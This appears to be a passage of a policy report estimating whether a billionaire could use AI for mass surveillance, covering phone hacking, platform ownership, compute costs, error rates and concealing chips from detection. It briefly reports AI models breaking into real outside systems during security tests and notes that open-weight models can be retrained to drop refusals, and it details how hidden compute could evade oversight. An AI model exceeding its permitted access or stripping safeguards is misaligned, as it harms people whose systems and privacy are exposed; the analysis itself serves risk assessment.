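A phone has to decrypt a message before displaying it, so someone who controls the phone can read the message without breaking the encryption. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), written by a former CIA officer for the agency's journal, leaves open whether AI will eventually defeat encryption. But AI-made fakes already make phishing more convincing, and an attacker who tricks someone into handing over a password can use it to get around the encryption.

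AI has also made it much cheaper to find software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A search costing less than $20,000 found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Such work used to take scarce specialists weeks or months.

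Models have since broken into companies that nobody meant to attack. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. These cases involved only a handful of organisations, but if models can break into companies by accident, a private team could probably use them to do so deliberately.

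Criminals are also using AI agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using them since September, according to CyberScoop (November 2026). The attackers often used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and it judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

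In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably compromise any computer system in the world, then use that access to read and make sense of all electronic communications. By powerful AI, he means something like millions of copies of a system that is more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which the essay suggests could be only a year or two away. Amodei worries mainly about governments, but he also lists AI companies as possible abusers. If he is right, someone who controlled such a system could collect messages and calls directly from phones, without tapping cables or breaking encryption.

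The argument is fairly convincing for any one system, but a universal system would have to compromise billions of them and stay hidden. Suppose that each hacked phone has a probability p of leading somebody to discover and report the attack, and that these chances are independent. With n hacked phones, the probability of at least one discovery is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each hacked phone has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the attack, an attacker who hacks 1,000 phones has a 0.1 percent chance of discovery. At a million phones, the chance is 63 percent. At three billion, the attacker should expect about 3,000 discoveries. One is enough to ruin the project, because Apple, Google or the app's developer can then fix the flaw for everybody with a current phone. The chance per phone may also be higher than one in a million. In 2019, WhatsApp caught the Israeli spyware company NSO Group within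 weeks of its attacks on about 1,400 WhatsApp users.

Phones also differ in model, software and settings, so a single flaw rarely works on all of them. Updates and restarts can remove spyware, so the attacker may have to break in again. If three billion phones each sent the attacker one megabyte a day, the daily total would be three million gigabytes, and that data would have to cross networks where security companies look for this kind of traffic.

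An attacker could reach many phones at once by corrupting an update that their owners install. In 2020 Russian intelligence corrupted an update to software from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers then exploited only around a hundred companies and a few government agencies, but a security firm still caught them within the year. Attackers could also hack the companies that carry messages. In 2024 US officials discovered that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had got into several American phone companies. The hackers took the call records of more than a million people but listened to the calls of far fewer. This method exposes ordinary calls and texts, but not WhatsApp messages, because WhatsApp's servers hold no readable copies.

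Defenders have AI too, and they often get it first. Anthropic gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies early access to its Mythos model so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Amodei expects defenders to have a better chance against AI-enabled attacks in computer security than in biology, if people invest in defence. But many cheap Android phones stop receiving updates after a few years, and an attacker can study a new patch to learn which flaw it fixes.

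AI could probably let a private team hack thousands of chosen people at a cost a billionaire would hardly notice. That would be dangerous, but far short of a universal system. Such a system would become more likely if one developer's models became so much better than everyone else's that defenders could neither find the flaws being exploited nor notice the intrusions. By late 2026, several companies had models that could break into real systems, so no developer was publicly known to have such a lead.

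### Owning the service

Users of a communications service send their data to the company's own computers, so the owner doesn't have to break into any system to get it. What the owner can read depends on the service.

| Service | What the owner can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Social network or email without end-to-end encryption | Messages, files, contacts, times and rough locations | Only what users encrypt themselves |
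| End-to-end encrypted messenger | Who contacts whom and when; messages that users report | Messages and calls, if the app works as promised |
| Phone company | Ordinary calls and texts, call records, the phone's location | Content sent through encrypted apps |
| Internet provider, including satellite | Which services a customer uses, when and how much | Nearly all content |
| AI chatbot | Whole conversations and uploaded files | Very little on most services |

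Private messages are easiest to read on social networks without end-to-end encryption. In 2020 hackers tricked Twitter employees into giving them access to internal tools, then opened the direct messages of 36 accounts. An owner could have the same access to every account. Twitter, now called X, introduced an encrypted messaging service, XChat, in 2025, but it stored users' private keys, protected by a PIN, on its own servers. X warned at the time that a malicious insider or X itself could compromise a conversation.

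Satellite internet gives its operator limited surveillance power. SpaceX's Starlink had more than nine million customers across most of the world at the end of 2025. The company can see where each dish is and which internet addresses its customers exchange data with, but like other providers, it can't read WhatsApp messages or encrypted web pages. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Starlink had changed its privacy policy to allow the use of customers' data for training AI unless they opted out. The change gives the company more freedom to use the data it holds but doesn't enable it to break other companies' encryption.

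People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, affairs and business plans, in full sentences and often under their real names, which gives the chatbots' owners information that older services rarely had. In mid-2025, ChatGPT alone received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day. Users also paste in emails and chats from other services, so a chatbot's owner can receive messages from people who have never used the chatbot.

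In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Marlinspike calls a chatbot conversation "a huge group chat" because the company stores it for training and analysis. AI companies score users' activity for signs of misuse and send the worst cases to human reviewers. Marlinspike thinks this is turning into the most efficient surveillance machinery ever built. The companies need to catch people who use their models for fraud or hacking, but the owner of this machinery could change its instructions to look for political opinions or business secrets instead. Marlinspike runs an alternative chatbot, Confer, which is designed so that only the user can read the conversation.

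End-to-end encryption hides messages from an app's owner only if the app works as claimed. The company that writes the app could release a version that copies messages before encrypting them. Such a change to WhatsApp would reach more than three billion people and bring its owner closer to a universal system than any hacker could get, although it would miss WeChat, iMessage and ordinary phone calls. In January 2026, a group of users sued Meta, alleging that its staff could read WhatsApp messages, which Meta denied. Green responded that a backdoor would almost certainly leave evidence in the app's code, which researchers can download and examine. An owner could try to alter the app for only a few users, but would then lose the scale needed for global surveillance.

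The maker of a phone's operating system is in an even stronger position, because the system handles everything on the screen. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, warns in The Prof G Pod's *Meredith Whittaker on Who Controls Your Data in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI agents built into operating systems can undermine encrypted apps. An assistant must read messages to summarise them, and if it does so on the company's servers, the text leaves the phone. However, no single person controls either of the two main phone systems. Apple has no controlling shareholder, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, only if their votes are combined.

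An owner who settles for the readable data on one service avoids nearly all of these problems. Messages there already reach the company's computers in a usable form, linked to accounts. The company already copies them for backups, spam filters, advertising or safety checks, so one more copy would be hard to spot from outside. In December 2025, Meta openly began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose adverts. A secret surveillance system would need similar engineering. Someone who already owns such a service could probably build this system in months, and the company's own engineers would be the most likely to notice.

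## Computing, cost and accuracy of the analysis

An operator who had the world's messages would still need to analyze them. Analysts could look at only a tiny share of Tempora's output. AI can now read every message at a cost that is a small part of a large fortune, but its mistakes matter much more for some uses than for others.

Governments already hold a lot of data that nobody reads. According to McKenzie in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, US banks and other firms send about four million reports of suspicious activity a year to FinCEN, a Treasury agency that reads almost none of them. If each report is 2,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes), or about 1,500 English words, a cheap model could read a year's worth for about $800.

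### How a message becomes an answer

Intelligence agencies probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets, according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026). A private system would need similar stages. Suppose that a shopkeeper in Lagos sends a supplier a voice note, partly in Yoruba and partly in English:

1. A speech-recognition model turns the recording into text. Language models can read many languages directly, so the system only has to translate what the operator wants to see.
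2. A small, cheap model labels the text with its topic, tone, and any names, places or sums of money. Most messages are greetings, jokes and arrangements, and go no further.
3. The system works out who the people are. The phone numbers identify the two accounts, but "my cousin at the port" takes more work.
4. The system adds the message to a network of contacts, which records who talks to whom and how often.
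5. It stores the text in an index that the operator can search by word, person, date or meaning. A search by meaning compares lists of numbers, as Lermen and colleagues' matching system does.
6. When the operator asks a question, the system finds the most relevant records and passes them to a stronger model, which writes an answer with links to the originals.

The third stage gets harder as the number of people grows. Lermen and colleagues tested their matching system on candidate pools of different sizes, setting the confidence threshold so that 90 percent of accepted matches were correct. The system found 68 percent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. Extending that trend gives about 45 percent for a million candidates and 27 percent for 100 million, though 100 million is far more than the researchers tested.

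Matching can be fairly cheap. Suppose a small model reads 100 candidate profiles of 500 tokens each, then a stronger one reads 3,000 tokens about the best candidate and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning. At late 2026 prices, that costs about 3 cents per account, or $31 million for a billion accounts. Sending an AI agent to search the web for each person would cost far more.

Building the contact network doesn't require a language model. If three billion people have 100 contacts each, there are 150 billion pairs. At 20 bytes a pair, the network takes up three terabytes and fits on one large hard drive. Deciding which links are meaningful is harder. With 100 contacts each, a person has up to 10,000 people within two steps and a million within three. The NSA used to follow phone records up to three steps from a suspect, which brought in huge numbers of people with no real connection to the suspect.

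### The cost of reading WhatsApp for a day

Two formulas give the cost and the number of chips:

$$\text{daily cost}=\text{tokens per day}\times\text{price per token}$$

$$\text{chips}=\frac{\text{tokens per second}}{\text{tokens one chip processes per second}}$$

WhatsApp is a good test case because it is the largest messaging service. *WhatsApp Key Statistics at a Glance (2026)*, published by TimelinesAI, a company that sells WhatsApp tools, estimates that the service carries 100 to 150 billion messages a day. At the higher figure and an assumed 20 tokens per message, WhatsApp's users write 3 trillion tokens a day.

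The programmer Simon Willison (2026) tracks what AI companies charge. In November 2026 the cheapest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. At that price, reading a day of WhatsApp messages costs:

$$3\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}\times\frac{\$0.10}{10^{6}\ \text{tokens}}=\$300{,}000$$

The number of chips needed depends on how fast each one can process text. For every token, a chip performs about two calculations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) therefore divides a chip's peak speed by twice the number of parameters to get an upper limit on tokens per second. One version of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at 835 trillion calculations a second, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). With a small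 model of 8 billion parameters, that chip's limit is about 52,000 tokens a second.

Chips don't reach their peak speed in practice. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) cites measurements of 34 to 48 percent of peak for part of the reading process. If the rest is similar, an H100 reads about 18,000 to 25,000 tokens a second. WhatsApp's 3 trillion tokens a day come to about 35 million a second, so reading them all would take about 1,400 to 2,000 H100s.

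Halving a model's number of parameters doubles the upper limit on its speed, so a model with 1 billion parameters could process text roughly eight times as fast as one with 8 billion. The smaller model would interpret messages less accurately, but it could filter out greetings before a more capable model processed the rest.

Someone with their own chips would probably pay less than the listed price. At 25,000 tokens a second, an H100 processes 90 million tokens an hour. An AI company would charge $9 for that many tokens, while renting the chip for an hour costs perhaps $3.

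The estimate of 150 billion messages a day could be too low. Meta (2026) told investors that WhatsApp had reached a record of 30 million messages a second, which is 17 times the average rate implied by that estimate. That was a peak, but the daily total could still be higher than 150 billion. Reading 500 billion messages a day would cost $1 million. The system would not need more chips to handle the peak, because messages could queue for a few hours.

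### Voice notes, pictures and storage

WhatsApp users also send about 7 billion voice notes a day, according to The Outlier (2024). If each lasts 30 seconds, that is 3.5 billion minutes. Estimates of call time range from more than 2 billion minutes a day (TimelinesAI) to a peak of 15 billion in April 2020 (Fortune, 2020). With the higher figure, voice notes and calls total 18.5 billion minutes a day. At 150 words a minute, the transcripts would contain 3.7 trillion tokens, somewhat more than all the written messages.

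Transcribing speech takes more computing than processing text. NVIDIA reported in September 2025 that one of its chips could produce 5,667 tokens a second with Whisper, a free speech-recognition model from OpenAI. That is about 28 minutes of speech every second. At this speed, transcribing WhatsApp's audio would take about 7,600 chips. If NVIDIA used a newer chip than the H100, the job could take two or three times as many H100s.

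A model may use around 1,000 tokens to read one image, about the same as 50 short messages. If one WhatsApp message in 20 contains a picture, the pictures would add 7.5 trillion tokens a day, more than the text and transcripts combined.

Storage costs very little if the system keeps only text. A message, with its sender, receiver and time, might take up 300 bytes, so a year of messages would fill about 16 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A search index might bring the total to 20 petabytes, less than 1 percent of the lowest estimate of the capacity of the NSA's Utah data centre. Compressed recordings of all the calls and voice notes would take up about 800 petabytes a year. An operator could delete most recordings after transcribing them, but could not then check a doubtful transcript against its recording.

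### Asking questions

The index lets the system answer questions without rereading everything each time. Rereading a year of WhatsApp messages would cost about $110 million per question, even with a cheap model. Using the index, the stronger model might read 5,000 tokens of selected records and write 500. The most expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so each answer would cost 6 cents.

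An operator could also run the stronger model on their own chips. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) collects speed tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, which anyone can download and run privately. On a server with eight H100 chips, it generated 579 tokens a second when each request contained 5,000 tokens and each answer 500, or about 100,000 answers a day. If requests and answers were both four times as long, the same server would produce only about 16,000 answers a day.

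The index could leave out relevant messages. If the first model labelled a message about a bribe as small talk, a search for bribery might never find it. To catch such mistakes, the operator would sometimes have to reprocess old messages with a better model or new instructions.

### What the whole system would cost

These estimates cover one day of WhatsApp traffic. Transcription costs assume $3 an hour per chip, and the costs of other work use the AI companies' prices.

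| Task | Assumption | Cost per day | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read written messages | 3 trillion tokens | $300,000 | 1,400 |
| Transcribe voice notes and calls | 18.5 billion minutes | $540,000 | 7,600 |
| Read the transcripts | 3.7 trillion tokens | $370,000 | 1,700 |
| Read pictures | 7.5 trillion tokens | $750,000 | 3,500 |
| Write labels and summaries | One token for every 20 read | $360,000 | 450 |
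| Answer questions | One million a day, top model | $60,000 | 80 |
| Store text and index | Three copies on hard drives | $10,000 | – |
| Total | | $2.4 million | About 15,000 |

The total is around $870 million a year. A universal system would also have to cover other services, so it might cost twice as much, about $1.7 billion a year, and use 30,000 chips or more. Even someone at the $50 billion threshold could pay for this for two years with about 7 percent of their fortune, if they could turn that much into cash, but they would also have to hide the chips.

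A platform owner's system would be far cheaper. If a social network's users sent 5 billion direct messages a day, reading them would cost $10,000 a day and take about 46 H100s, or six servers. The owner of a popular chatbot would have more text to read, because people write to it at length. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 2.5 trillion tokens a day, nearly as much as WhatsApp's written messages.

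At the other extreme, the system would analyze everything people say aloud. In 2007, Matthias Mehl and colleagues reported that students in the United States and Mexico spoke about 16,000 words a day. If all 8 billion people did so, they would produce about 170 trillion tokens a day. Reading the transcripts would require 79,000 H100s and cost $17 million a day. Transcribing the speech first would require about 350,000 chips and cost another $25 million a day, bringing the total to $15 billion a year. Only the very richest people could afford that, and no network of microphones exists to collect the speech.

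Analysing camera footage costs even more. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that using AI to watch America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumes one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens. One camera would therefore use 8.6 million tokens a day, as many as it takes to process the written messages of several thousand WhatsApp users. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year, which would cut the cost to $300 million within two years. His estimate excludes the cost of sending the footage to the computers.

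The price per token affects all these totals the most. The service LLM Gateway lists small open-weight models at $0.03 per million tokens read, while the best closed models cost $8, so reading a day of WhatsApp messages would cost $90,000 with the former and $24 million with the latter. The number of times the system reads each message matters next most, since reading everything ten times costs ten times as much. By comparison, the uncertainty about WhatsApp's traffic hardly matters. A sensible operator would use a cheap model to read everything and an expensive one for perhaps one message in a thousand, which would add only $24,000 a day.

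### Running the models in private

An operator who used OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for this work would give that company a copy of the messages. Both companies also look for misuse, and a customer spending hundreds of thousands of dollars a day would attract attention. They might not recognise the work as surveillance, because it can consist of ordinary-looking tasks such as summarising, searching and ranking, as Lermen and colleagues point out about their own method. But the company could still have records to give investigators later.

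Open-weight models avoid this problem, because the developer can't see what people do with their own copies or cut off access to them. They may also refuse fewer requests. In one of Lermen and colleagues' tests, a closed Google model would not summarise the comments of 83 people because of inappropriate content, which is also common in private messages. Anyone who has an open-weight model's files can retrain it to stop refusing.

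The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 at its launch in October 2026 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Willison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53. Moonshot released Kimi's weights in early November, but OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models that month. Patel suggests that if the best closed models of early 2027 are capable of mass surveillance, open-weight ones will be too by late 2027 or 2028, which implies a lag of up to about a year.

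Even a lag of that length would not stop a project that takes one or two years, because most of the work is easy for current models. Patel argues that a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to take notes on a camera feed. LLM Gateway similarly claims that cheap models are good enough for sorting and summarising, though it profits when customers use them. A lag would matter more for answering complicated questions, where a weaker model is more likely to miss a connection between records.

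### Mistakes in transcripts, translations and answers

Speech-recognition models sometimes transcribe words that nobody said. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper in 2023 and found entire made-up phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of its transcripts. Nearly 40 percent of these were harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent remark. A system looking for threats would tend to flag transcripts with such additions. Newer models probably do better, but at the old rate, the transcripts of 70 million of WhatsApp's daily voice notes would contain made-up text.

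Accuracy also varies between languages. In November 2025 Meta released free speech-recognition models for more than 1,600 languages. Their error rate was below one character in ten for 78 percent of those languages and higher for the rest. Private speech is even harder to transcribe, because people use slang and often switch languages mid-sentence.

Translation errors can have serious consequences. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic, because Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Language models today are much less likely to make that mistake, but they have less text to learn from in Yoruba than in English. Languages that models handle less well may also cost more to analyse. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many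 tokens in one language as in another.

The model that answers the questions can also name the wrong person or make things up. Lermen and colleagues used their agent to try to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. It named 11, but two of them had academic profiles that contradicted the interview. The operator could catch some of these mistakes by checking each claim against the original messages. The risk is greatest when the records contain little about a person, since the model may then fill the gaps with something plausible.

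### Finding strangers and watching known people

Even small error rates cause trouble when a system looks for something rare. Suppose that 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning a terrorist attack. A detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It finds 9,900 of the plotters but also flags about 80 million innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is really a plotter is

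$$\frac{0.99\times10{,}000}{0.99\times10{,}000+0.01\times7{,}999{,}990{,}000}\approx0.00012$$

or about one in 8,100. For half of the flagged people to be plotters, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 800,000.

AI makes it cheaper to check the flagged people. One person spending five minutes on each of the 80 million cases would need more than 3,000 years of full-time work. One of the most expensive models could read 10,000 tokens about each case for about $6.4 million in total. If this second check were also 99 percent accurate, and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, about 1.2 percent of the people still flagged would be plotters. A third check of the same kind would raise the share to 55 percent.

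The checks would share many of their mistakes. Several models can wrongly flag a teenager who quotes a violent film, because they all analyze the same words. Additional checks help most when they use different evidence, such as purchases or travel. The operator would also struggle to measure the error rate. There are few known plotters to test the system on, and confirming a false-alarm rate of one in 800,000 would require testing it on millions of people known to be innocent. The system could also miss careful plotters, who may write nothing incriminating.

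Common traits are much easier to find. If one person in ten holds a certain political opinion, a detector with the same 99 percent accuracy is right about 92 percent of the people it flags. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, an earlier system that inferred personal attributes from online posts with 85 to 92 percent accuracy. Schneier, in *AI and Mass Spying*, imagines asking a surveillance system for everyone who is plotting a crime, spreading a rumour or planning to attend a protest. Such a system would be much better at finding protesters than terrorists, because protesters may number in the millions and often tell their friends where they are going, while terrorists are rare and have reason to hide.

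The system is most reliable when the operator already knows whom to watch. WhatsApp's 3 billion users send 150 billion messages a day, an average of 50 each, or about 365,000 tokens per person a year. One of the best models could read a year of one person's messages for about $3, and those of 1,000 ministers, judges and executives for about $3,000. It would misread some of them, but an assistant could check anything important against the original, and a false alarm would take the operator a few minutes to deal with.

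## Hiding the computers

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large number of them needs a big power supply and bulky cooling equipment. Somebody also has to make, sell and deliver the chips. Researchers have studied how outsiders could use these traces to find an undeclared data centre, mostly to learn whether governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI. Their results give a rough idea of how many chips a billionaire could hide, but are much less useful for working out what a known data centre is for.

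### Chip sales records

Investigators could start with sales records, because few companies make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A universal system might need about 30,000 chips, or 3 percent of that million.

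Smuggling shows how many chips can evade official controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export rules. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.) But smuggling leaves evidence, and indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these chips. Investigators can also find very small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade and company data to identify 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought as part of much larger contracts.

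C4ADS had a reason to look because the US restricts those chips, but a billionaire who bought chips legally and installed them at home would not give investigators that reason.

### Cooling equipment seen from above

From the air, a data centre can look like a warehouse, except for its cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses free, low-resolution satellite images to see when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. It then uses sharper images to count the cooling units and the fans on each, and estimates from these how much power the computers inside can use.

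Koopmanschap and Barten explain why cooling equipment can reveal large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, they appear on 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres but only 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

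Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most facilities with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but far fewer smaller ones. Their main evidence is a test of a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, and they acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the threshold assumes that nobody is hiding the building. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

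Some surveillance systems would fall above this threshold and others below it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, or 1.6 kilowatts each. At that rate, the systems described earlier would use this much power:

| System | H100s | Power | Above 10 megawatts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's system reading 5 billion direct messages a day | 46 | 75 kilowatts | No |
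| Open-data system comparing profiles for a billion accounts over three months | 260 | 420 kilowatts | No |
| All of WhatsApp's written messages | 1,400–2,000 | 2–3 megawatts | No |
| WhatsApp with calls, voice notes and pictures | 15,000 | 24 megawatts | Yes |
| Universal system | 30,000 | 49 megawatts | Yes |

The open-data figure covers only the first stage of matching, and the stronger model that checks the candidates would need more chips. The newest chips use roughly 40 percent less power for the same work, according to Parshall's figures, but a universal system would still draw nearly 30 megawatts. A text-only system could stay well under the threshold.

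### Electricity use

Electricity records may reveal a site too small to notice from above. Parshall looks for groups of 16 to 2,048 chips and, unlike most researchers in this field, considers "private but well-funded actors" as well as states.

Sixteen H100s use as much power as about 20 American homes, so nobody could run them unnoticed on a household connection. Sacramento's electricity company used to help police find cannabis growers by sending them the addresses of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the 16 chips use.

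The computers would be easier to hide in commercial buildings. About 943,000 such buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but most use much less at night, while AI chips can run around the clock. Engineers measure how steady a building's power use is with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5. Of 796 buildings in one sample that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. A small data centre with its own meter would therefore be easy to identify if somebody searched the meter records for it.

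Chips that share a meter with a larger business are much harder to find. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the chips, since a bigger addition would be noticeable. By that rule, about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips, but fewer than a thousand could hide 2,048. Only about fifty could hide 20,000 chips, which would draw 32 megawatts and take up more than 5,000 square metres. They include refineries, steel mills and chip factories, and regulators already collect detailed records on them.

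Sensors further up the grid can sometimes detect the chips switching on. At one meter serving about a megawatt of demand, a jump of 26 kilowatts stood out clearly at night, but ordinary equipment caused larger jumps during the day. The United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from substations to customers, so even one false alarm per line per day would add up to 6 million a month.

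An owner could divide the chips among many businesses, but each extra site gives inspectors another chance to find one. Suppose that S of N possible sites contain hidden chips, and that a visit to the right site finds them with probability d. To have a chance g of finding at least one group of chips, inspectors must visit about

$$k=\frac{N\left[1-(1-g)^{1/S}\right]}{d}$$

sites chosen at random. For 131 groups of 16 chips among 235,000 sites, a 95 percent chance takes about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year for two years, if every visit to the right site succeeds. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A universal system split the same way would occupy about 1,900 sites, and fewer than 200 random visits a year would probably expose one of them. Each site would also need electricians and technicians, any of whom might talk.

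Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that the theft took place at around 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as 16 chips. The province's electricity company, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and later compared the power entering each feeder line with the total on customers' bills. It credits the programme with cutting theft by more than 80 percent, though most of the comparisons began late and explain only part of the reduction.

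This precedent applies to people who steal power, because comparing supply with bills reveals only power that nobody pays for, and BC Hydro had a financial reason to look for it. Parshall points out that the company would find a customer who paid for the power on a commercial meter only if a regulator asked it to look for such customers.

### Under the sea

Some people have suggested hiding data centres underwater, where the sea would cool the chips and block the view from above. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a leading AI model on the seabed. It found that power and cooling were manageable. The main difficulty was maintenance, because technicians constantly have to replace or reconnect parts during a large training run. When Meta trained one of its Llama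 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

Teague and colleagues conclude that only a state willing to accept high costs and long delays could hide a computing site that needs undersea power cables. The site might escape notice entirely once it was operating, but its construction probably wouldn't. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables the site would need, and commercial ships carry transponders that anyone can track.

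Breakdowns would disrupt a surveillance system less than a training run, because the remaining servers can keep processing messages when one fails. Microsoft left 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and less than 1 percent of them failed. But a private person would still have to hire ships to put servers there. Teague and colleagues think the computers would be much easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building, where lorries can deliver equipment and workers can come and go without raising suspicion.

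### How much a state could hide

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario running to 2040 in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two governments would first find each other's chips. The biggest data centres are too large to hide, and inspectors would find most of the other chips through the records of chip makers and their customers. The group estimates that inspectors would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

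The group's more detailed estimate, with 80 percent confidence, is that a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Applied to the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, that is 20,000 to 280,000 chips. A universal system would fit near the bottom of that range.

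China, however, has its own chip factories, and its government can punish anyone who talks and order power companies to cooperate. A billionaire has none of these advantages, so the estimate is probably too high for a private project facing the same inspectors.

### No inspectors are looking

A private project would not face the inspectors proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), because the treaty they would enforce does not exist. Under that treaty, owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Inspectors could enter buildings, and might even visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a data centre. Finding an undeclared data centre would be enough to prove a violation.

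As of December 2026, an American billionaire can lawfully buy 30,000 chips, install them openly in a company building and use them without telling any authority what they are for. Export rules limit which countries the chips can go to, but they don't require domestic buyers to disclose how they will use them. Governments may not be monitoring AI computing closely either. In 2026, IFP, a US think tank, recommended that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor it, which suggests that their existing ones are incomplete.

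The satellite threshold therefore matters much less than it first appears. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and this is probably an undercount. The building housing a universal system would be one more of these. Somebody could photograph it, measure its cooling equipment and publish its owner's name without learning that it was being used to read people's messages.

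Even the organisations that track AI computing most closely know little about how owners use it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers ownership but not use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use, but only for five large AI developers and in broad categories such as research, training and running models. Outsiders could not tell from these figures whether a model was answering customers or summarising their private messages.

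An owner of so many chips would need a believable reason for having them, but would not have to be an AI company. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips at the time. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained that the fund wanted a method that could describe the entire financial market. The fund did use AI to trade, and it later used its chips and expertise to start the AI developer DeepSeek. Nothing suggests that High-Flyer was hiding anything, but its case shows that outsiders will accept an investment firm as the owner of a very large computer.

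### Training a model and running one

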